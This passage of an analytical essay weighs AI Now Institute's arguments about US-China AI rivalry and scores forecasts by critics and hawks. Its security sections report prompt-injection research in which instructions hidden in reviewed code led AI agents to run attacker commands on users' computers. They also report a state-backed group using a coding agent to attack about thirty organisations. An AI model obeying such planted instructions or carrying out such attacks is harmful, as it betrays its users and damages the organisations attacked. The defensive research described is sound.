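The paper's other historical example is closer to the present argument than the missile gap is, since it involves the same technology, a foreign rival and heavy public spending. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce broad advances in AI. Its supporters hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed to reach its own goals, and Japan never came to dominate AI. The comparison is weakened, however, by the fact that AI barely worked in the 1980s, whereas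 it has more than a billion users in 2026.

AI Now isn't consistent about what counts as evidence that a model is good. The chapter calls the tests that companies use to measure progress "narrow, vague, and self-serving". A few pages later, the report argues that AI doesn't have to be so big because DeepSeek's R1 matched leading American models at a far smaller scale. But the main evidence that R1 matched them was its scores on tests of the kind the chapter criticizes. Kaufmann criticized officials for a similar double standard.

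Distillation creates another problem for AI Now's use of R1. If DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as David Sacks had alleged months before the report, then R1 partly depended on the enormous American models it was supposed to make unnecessary. AI Now has its own good reason to find out how much DeepSeek copied, because the answer affects its argument that AI can be built more cheaply.

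### The engineer's standard

AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, wants people to judge claims about AI by the standards of safety engineering. Before anyone may rely on a reactor or an aircraft's flight controls, the builder has to say what the system is for, work out how it could fail and how serious each failure would be, and produce evidence that such failures are rare enough. In a 2023 report, AI Now similarly called on companies to "affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm".

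Khlaaf applies this standard to warnings as well as products. In November 2026, WIRED asked ten experts about the real dangers of AI. According to the summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment.

The standard guards well against exaggeration. A person who says that China will use AI to win a war would have to name the system, the task and the evidence that it works, and many warnings about the AI race don't even name a system. The standard works less well for dangers that haven't happened yet. Nuclear engineers can take the risk of a meltdown seriously before one happens by reasoning from how the reactor works, and people who worry about AI's future abilities think they are doing the same. Khlaaf can fairly answer that their reasoning is much looser than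 an engineer's, but that means the analysis should be better, and the danger could still be real.

This view of AI strongly affects how serious theft seems. Suppose a Chinese company obtained the weights of the best American model. If the model could give its owner a lasting military advantage, the theft would be a disaster, and the United States might reasonably accept expensive export controls and close surveillance of AI companies to prevent it. If the model is a commercial product that invents facts and fails at basic tasks, as Brennan and colleagues describe today's systems, the theft mainly hurts the American company that built it, which now has a cheaper competitor. Strict measures to prevent that would be hard to justify, especially if they put innocent Chinese researchers under suspicion.

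A model could also fall between these descriptions and be about as important as a good radar or a new machine tool. A country would certainly want to protect such a model, but would not treat its loss as the end of the contest. AI Now and the more alarmed hawks say little about this possibility, which would justify moderate precautions against theft.

The engineer's standard also measures reliability from the point of view of someone a failure would harm. An attacker can tolerate many more failures. No sensible person would trust a system that worked one time in twenty to run a power station, but an attacker who tried a hacking tool with that success rate on a hundred organizations could expect to get into about five.

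Attackers already use commercial models in this way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its Claude Code agent, an AI that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to attack about thirty organizations at once. AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had ordinary access to the American model, so they didn't need to steal it. But Anthropic could notice them and shut them out, which it couldn't do if they were running a stolen copy on their own computers.

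### Commercial AI in military systems

The AI Now Institute is concerned with national security. Its *Research* page lists a June 2024 paper on how to assure the safety and security of military AI, an October 2024 paper on the risks of commercial AI in military settings, and an April 2025 report on the national security risks of weaker safety rules.

The 2025 report gives some of the reasons for concern. Attackers can tamper with the web pages that models learn from, or trick a model into revealing private information. If banks, hospitals and schools all depend on the same cloud company, one failure can affect them all. The danger is greatest where mistakes can kill people, as in defence, which the report describes as one of the industry's main markets.

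In July 2026 AI Now published its most concrete security research, *Double Agents*. Khlaaf and a colleague, Boyan Milanov, tested how AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check other people's software for security problems, a use the companies often advertise. They showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the material being checked, and that the agent would follow them and run the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

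In its summary of the research, the AI Now Institute attributes the weakness to the design of the models, which can't reliably distinguish material they should read from instructions they should follow. Existing safeguards failed to stop the attack. The institute doesn't think human supervision is enough either, because people who have to approve many actions in a row get tired and stop checking. It advises against using AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

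The experiment is strong evidence that these agents weren't safe for that job in July 2026. It is weaker evidence that such agents may never be fit for national security work, since one successful attack can't rule out better designs. The advice must also be weighed against the risk of not using AI. In a 2026 report, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expected advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term, because AI shortens an attacker's work more easily than a defender's. If attackers use AI anyway, defenders who refuse to may fall further behind. AI Now has shown that defenders who do use it may let attackers in, but not that this is the greater danger.

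The summary refers to "attackers" throughout without identifying them. Milanov made a similar point in October 2026, telling The New York Times that companies are responsible for failing to apply standard security measures, according to AI Now's press page. In February, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, Khlaaf told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Anthropic had always fallen short in preventing harm to people, in a comment the AI Now Institute reproduces.

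An engineer has good reasons to focus on the weakness. A company can repair its own software but can't reform a foreign intelligence service, and the repair works against criminals as well as spies. But a government with a limited budget also has to decide which systems to protect first, so it needs to know who is likely to attack and what they want.

AI Now's findings lend some support to people who worry about Chinese theft. If an AI company lets such agents work inside its systems, a spy might take control of one and use it to reach secret code or model weights. AI Now and the hawks could therefore both support a rule requiring AI companies to secure their own systems, though for different reasons.

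### Doubts about AI and evidence about China

In September 2026, two weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, Kak joined a panel on AI policy at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. The other speakers included Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven. Hendrix, the moderator, began by reading out recent headlines, including reports that Iran had used an Anthropic model to target American warships and that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had used Anthropic's AI to try to build ballistic missiles. He then asked the speakers to set China aside for a moment and say what Congress should do about AI (Hendrix 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

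AI Now usually approaches the subject by starting with American companies and American law. In October, its press page summarized an interview in which Kak discussed the power of technology monopolies and a "slow bailout" of AI companies at public expense. This was much the same argument as in the 2025 report, though the theft allegations had grown much more serious over the intervening year.

A hawk could object that AI Now relies on doubts about AI where it needs evidence about China. The institute has gathered some evidence about Chinese law and public opinion, but very little about how good Chinese models are, what the Chinese military does with them or how much Chinese companies have copied. These gaps don't matter much if AI is mostly hype, but otherwise AI Now has given its readers almost no reason to feel safe. Its doubts are also convenient, because it is easier to argue for strict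 regulation of American companies if there is nothing important for China to win.

The headlines that Hendrix read out make this objection harder to dismiss. They rest on Anthropic's own account, and the attempt to build a missile with AI may not have succeeded. But people with a great deal at stake evidently thought an unreliable commercial product was worth using in a war.

AI Now's best answer is that most of its argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. Brennan and colleagues write that the industry's path is harmful "whether or not the technology even works well". They would worry about a monopoly on a powerful technology at least as much as one on a poor technology. The July research also gives people who fear China a reason to slow down. If China's hackers are as capable as the hawks believe, rushing agents that they can hijack into American military networks would help them.

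The answer works because an AI agent can be powerful enough to break into a foreign network but too easily fooled to guard one's own reliably. In that case AI Now is right to oppose hasty military use, however dangerous China may be. But a stolen copy of that agent would still be valuable to an attacker, and AI Now couldn't say the theft didn't matter without evidence about China, which it has hardly begun to collect.

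## How the critics' predictions have fared

In 2024 and 2025, several critics made predictions based on the view that AI is weaker than its makers say and that warnings about China mostly serve the people who give them. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to check much of what they had predicted. They had been considerably more accurate about American politics than about the technology.

### The scoring rule

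A prediction counts only if it has a date, an identifiable source and an outcome that other people can check. Recommendations don't count, which excludes Werner's plan to invite Chinese companies to build factories in the United States and Khlaaf's advice to keep AI agents out of national security work. Kulacki's expectation that economic rivalry will end in armed conflict doesn't count either, because it has no date after which continued peace would prove it wrong.

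A claim about the present can also count as a prediction if later evidence could contradict it. The critics mostly write about what is happening now and what to do about it, so there would otherwise be very little to score.

The verdicts are as of 5 December 2026. "Borne out" means the predicted thing happened. "Partly" means it happened in a weaker form, or for a different reason than the critic expected. "Not" means the evidence clearly contradicts the prediction. "Undecided" means the deadline hasn't passed or public evidence can't settle the matter.

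These verdicts are not adjusted for how hard each prediction was. It is much easier to be right that a visible trend will continue than that it will turn, and several of the critics' successes were predictions that a trend would continue.

### Resistance to regulation, worked through in full

A 2024 Responsible Statecraft article on AI executives made the clearest forecast. It predicted that attempts to regulate AI would meet "greater resistance over time" as more companies came to see minimal regulation as good for business. Anyone can check this forecast, but it has no end date, so any verdict is provisional.

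It also predicted that resistance would grow and that the companies' economic interests would be the cause. Critics of several kinds add that the opponents would use the race with China as an argument.

Resistance was already strong in 2024. According to the same article, Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, had said that his party wouldn't support any meaningful AI regulation, because it wanted to preserve American dominance. Resistance could grow from there only if opponents did more than stop Congress from passing laws.

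Federal efforts against AI regulation escalated after Trump took office, as the critics had predicted. On his first day in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a Data & Society brief on Trump's industrial policy, was still describing attempts to block state and local rules in June 2026. Blocking state rules goes further than declining to regulate, which leaves states free to write their own.

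Opponents of AI restrictions also kept citing competition with China. In July 2026, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The companies argued that such restrictions would push innovation abroad and let China dominate the field. Two months later, when asked about slowing or regulating the industry, Trump answered by citing the American lead over China.

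The evidence against the forecast comes mainly from the autumn. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of the proposed slowdown discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

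A voluntary delay isn't a law, and a company may offer restraint to avoid being forced into it. But Responsible Statecraft expected companies' interests to harden their opposition, and this didn't happen at some of the most important companies. Anthropic didn't sign the July letter either, although Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

The article's forecast has been partly right. Resistance grew for about two years, more or less as predicted, but then some of the industry began to argue for slowing down. The forecast will look wrong if Congress passes a binding law on frontier models in 2027, and right if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them.

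The narrower prediction that opponents would cite China has been correct throughout. It was also easy to make, since the argument was already in Mark Zuckerberg's notes in 2018.

### Subsidies, break-ups and military work

In AI Now's June 2025 report, Brennan and colleagues made several forecasts about what the new administration would do for the industry. They acknowledged that Trump's industrial policy for AI was still unclear, but expected the support begun under Biden to accelerate rapidly. A year later, Chen found that the government had intervened heavily on the industry's side, including by buying shares in suppliers, so this forecast was clearly right. Chen isn't an independent source, since he is listed as a contributor to the AI Now report, but the share purchases are a matter of public record.

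The same report said that Google was about to argue that breaking it up would harm national security, and that this argument might derail bold antitrust remedies. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, as the Justice Department had asked. He based his decision largely on the new competition Google faced from AI chatbots and on doubts about whether a sale was a suitable remedy for the offence. AI Now's forecast is rated "partly" because the outcome was close to the one it expected, but AI helped Google avoid a break-up mainly by changing the market, which was not the cause it had expected.

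Brennan and colleagues also correctly predicted that the administration would expect AI companies to serve the state more directly, putting less effort into targeted advertising and more into national security. The companies were already moving that way. Meta had offered its Llama models to national security agencies in November 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance. Within a year of the report, Hegseth had ordered an "AI-first" military, and Google and OpenAI had agreed to put their models on classified networks. Even Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon fits the prediction, because it arose when the government wanted more from the company than Anthropic was willing to give.

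It is hard to show with numbers whether military spending on AI has grown, though almost everyone in this debate expects growth and the new agreements make it very likely. The best available figure, the $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI contractors, covers only one year, so it can't show a trend. Those contractors are lobbying much more in the hope of receiving funding, but that doesn't measure how much they get. González's remark that funding can keep growing as long as taxpayers can be convinced isn't a forecast, because it would be true whether or not funding grew.

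González made a riskier prediction in 2024, that Silicon Valley's habits would produce expensive military technology that was unreliable and unsafe. Ukraine's trouble with American drones supports it, and so does AI Now's demonstration that an attacker can hijack commercial AI agents. Neither tests the systems the Pentagon has bought since 2024. The Pentagon publishes little about how well those systems work, so it is still unclear whether González was right.

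### Cooperation with Beijing

Kulacki wrote in 2025 that Chinese leaders worried about AI's effects on society and might be willing to share what they had learned about governing it. Many people in Washington considered such cooperation unrealistic. Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, and AI was a main subject of the last two meetings.

In September Xi spent three days in Washington. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

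The two governments published separate texts that differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed on the term. China's State Council called it the AI dialogue. The difference is harmless, but it shows how easily the two sides can describe the same agreement differently, which would matter more in an agreement about weapons.

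Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If that happens, it will be close to what Kulacki had in mind.

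AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the agreement reached in Shenzhen in November. His account includes a promise that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and a different promise that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second would let the drone choose for itself as long as a person had ordered the operation.

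Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Biden and Xi made a similar pledge in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. So when Kulacki wrote, there was already one small example of the cooperation he thought possible.

The critics were partly right. China was willing to talk and make promises, so the hawks who thought it pointless to ask were too pessimistic. But nobody outside the two governments can yet check whether either side is keeping its promises. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

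The meetings also test the critics' belief that talk of a race makes cooperation impossible. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview urged American companies to keep their lead. When the leaders agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Race talk didn't prevent an agreement, but it seems to have limited what the agreement covered.

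Theft remained a separate dispute. In AsiaOne's account of the interview, Bessent discussed chips, tariffs and cyberattacks that use Chinese models, but mentioned no agreement on distillation.

### How far behind China is

González argued in 2024 that Americans were overestimating China's AI. Developments over the next two years weakened that claim. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on SCSP's index, though the gap then widened again. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models of that quality.

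Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. Within a week CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious attacks let the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To control the network, a model must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at cyberattacks until K3 appeared.

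| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | Not stated | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

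The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's score of zero out of 41 doesn't prove that it can never succeed, but if the flaws are typical, its true success rate is probably below about 7 per cent, against nearly 50 per cent for the American models. Moonshot's claim to have caught up was wrong, at least for this skill.

The tests cover only cyberattacks, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal can't switch off an American model's safeguards but can download K3, so for that criminal the practical difference between the models is smaller than the scores suggest.

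Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reads the assessment as putting K3 about six months behind in cyber ability, though the assessment itself gives no figure in months. He puts China 6 to 8 months behind overall, which would make K3 roughly equal to the best American models of the previous winter. There are also signs that the gap is narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes an analysis in which UK AISI found that the cyber gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during the year.

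González's judgement has therefore not held up for publicly available models. González's readers would have expected the Chinese models of 2026 to be much worse than they are. The evidence that Moonshot copied an American model may give some support to the argument that China's independent ability is still overestimated, but a copied skill works as well as an original one. The question remains open for AI inside the Chinese armed forces, which outsiders can't test.

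Moonshot's claims in July would also have led readers to overestimate China's progress. Chinese companies, like American hawks, benefit from exaggerating that progress, and only the tests could show how large the exaggeration was.

### Whether export controls failed

Critics of export controls make at least three predictions: that the controls won't stop China from building competitive models, that they won't even slow China down, and that they'll backfire by forcing China to make good chips of its own. R1 and K3 have confirmed the first. But few supporters of the controls promised that they would stop China altogether, so the other two predictions matter more.

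Kulacki takes the second position. He concluded in 2025 that decades of American restrictions had failed to slow Chinese technology. The best evidence against him is Moonshot's reported fear that its major releases would take twice as long if it lost its overseas computing power, which suggests that restrictions can slow a Chinese company. K3 is further evidence, because it is too big for an ordinary computer and has to run on specialised chips, nearly all of which come from American companies. The White House says Moonshot also trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

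If that's true, the controls failed in the sense that they leaked badly. But a company that goes to Thailand for American chips presumably couldn't get good enough ones at home. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology just to keep its place. That conclusion suits his recommendation to cut China off from American computing power, but the argument holds up fairly well on its own.

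The evidence on Chinese chip production is thinner. Recorded Future, which sells security research, judges in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that China's chip industry has made notable advances but is still unlikely to meet the fast-growing demand for AI chips. Bessent, defending his own government's policy, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, but he gave no figures.

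In the same interview, though, Bessent mentioned something that supports the third prediction. China is allowed to buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, but has ordered very few, which he attributed to its effort to build its own chips. A backfire would begin this way, with Chinese chipmakers gaining the customers Nvidia lost, using the money to improve, and eventually leaving Washington with nothing to withhold. Buying so few H200s could also leave Chinese AI companies short of chips for several years. Beijing would then have caused some of the slowdown itself, and neither side could fairly credit that part to the controls.

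The second and third predictions therefore remain undecided. The new limits on remote access to chips took effect only in November, so it is too early to know their effects.

### Scepticism about AGI

AI Now's claim that AGI is a myth can't be scored because, as the institute complains, AGI has no agreed definition. But the chapter that makes the claim also contains statements about what AI can and can't do, and some of those are specific enough to check.

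The boldest prediction is that large models can never be intelligent in the way humans are. Brennan and colleagues cite scholars who hold this view, arguing that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. Brennan and colleagues call this a more fundamental debunking of AGI than a survey in which 84 per cent of respondents thought that neural networks alone weren't enough. They also quote Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who complained that tests reward models for being obedient students when hard problems need bold new ideas.

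On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, guiding the approach at first but falling behind the model near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

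Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the model had no proof to copy. One can still say that it recombined existing ideas, but human mathematicians do that too. If recombining ideas can settle such a famous problem, then describing the model's work that way shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about what AI will do next. The verdict on this claim is "not".

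The proof does less to weaken another of AI Now's complaints, that models produce false claims and leave people to check them. Lean solves that problem for mathematics because it rejects false steps, but most work has no such checker. A legal brief or intelligence assessment written by a model can still present false claims as certain, and a person has to catch them.

AI Now's predictions did worse on capability than on cost, where they seem to have been partly right. In its report, AI Now took R1 as a sign that frugality would be a key competitive advantage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which was designed to match much larger models, fits that expectation. Kimi K3 doesn't, since Moonshot made it larger than earlier Chinese models and charges more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagships.

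The report's economic claims were blunter. In June 2025 it stated that AI had no profitable uses, that none "are even on the horizon", and that the industry was a bubble. Investors then valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and a year later the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. This rise doesn't refute the claim, because valuations reflect investors' hopes and also rise in a bubble. A better test is whether AI companies earn more than they spend over several years, and it is too early to know. So far, though, anyone who sold in 2025 because of the claim has missed out on gains.

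### The hawks under the same rule

The best-known official warning comes from the 2021 final report of Schmidt's commission, which stated that the United States would likely lose its lead in AI to China within the next decade if it didn't act. That decade ends in 2031. As of December 2026, the United States is still ahead, but by less than in 2023.

The warning is hard to score because it is conditional. The United States did act, most obviously by restricting chip exports from October 2022. Supporters of the commission can say that the warning worked if the country still leads in 2031, or that the government did too little if it doesn't. A conditional warning can be checked only if it specifies in advance how much action would be enough. This one is unresolved for now and may remain so.

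Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, made much riskier predictions. It drew on ideas that, according to Transformer, had become popular among American policymakers: AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

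The first of these predictions came true. What counts as outpacing a graduate is debatable, but few graduates could have contributed much to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second is undecided, with a year to go, and it has the problem AI Now complains about, the lack of a definition. Still, Aschenbrenner has been a much better guide to the speed of AI progress than AI Now.

Aschenbrenner also forecast that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No publicly confirmed case fits the forecast. Linwei Ding took Google's secrets before it was made, and distillation is a different act from the theft it described. But a theft could have stayed secret, so the forecast remains undecided, and the public may never be able to settle it.

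Neither Responsible Statecraft's 2024 article nor AI Now's chapters on AGI and the arms race contain any forecast about Chinese theft of AI technology, though critics may have made one elsewhere. Both hawks and critics who believe the theft warnings are exaggerated could easily state what they expect to see, such as how far Chinese models will fall behind once distillation gets harder.

### The scores, and how little they prove

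Eleven predictions by critics are too few to give a meaningful percentage, and they aren't independent, since six come from one AI Now report and two each from González and Kulacki. The hawks' four predictions come from one commission and one essay. A different choice of authors could change the totals a lot, and famous forecasts are more likely to be checked.

None of these forecasts includes a probability. If "likely" means 70 per cent, about three in ten such forecasts should turn out wrong, so one wrong forecast is weak evidence about the forecaster's judgement.

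Every political forecast was at least partly right, while none of the six about technology was fully right. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, because it fits what the critics know. AI Now's leaders have worked in government and have studied lobbying for years. The political forecasts were also easier to make, since the critics mostly expected existing trends to continue. That approach worked badly for technology, where they expected the AI of 2025 to stay much the same.

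| Prediction | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Critics on politics** | | |
| Resistance to AI regulation will grow as more companies gain from weak rules | Responsible Statecraft, 2024 | Partly |
| Government support for the AI industry will accelerate under Trump | Brennan and colleagues, 2025 | Borne out |
| Google's national security argument may derail a break-up | Brennan and colleagues, 2025 | Partly |
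| The administration will want AI companies to do more national security work | Brennan and colleagues, 2025 | Borne out |
| China may be willing to cooperate on governing AI | Kulacki, 2025 | Partly |
| **Critics on technology** | | |
| Silicon Valley's military technology will be costly, unreliable and unsafe | González, 2024 | Undecided |
| Americans overestimate China's AI | González, 2024 | Not, for public models |
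| American restrictions don't slow Chinese technology | Kulacki, 2025 | Undecided |
| Frugal models will have a key competitive advantage | Brennan and colleagues, 2025 | Partly |
| AI can only remix what people have already made | Scholars cited by Brennan and colleagues, 2025 | Not |
| AI has no profitable uses in sight and is a bubble | Brennan and colleagues, 2025 | Undecided |
| **Hawks** | | |
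| Without action, the United States will likely lose its AI lead within a decade | Schmidt's commission, 2021 | Undecided |
| AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Borne out |
| AGI is plausible by 2027 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Undecided |
| American laboratories will leak key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Undecided |
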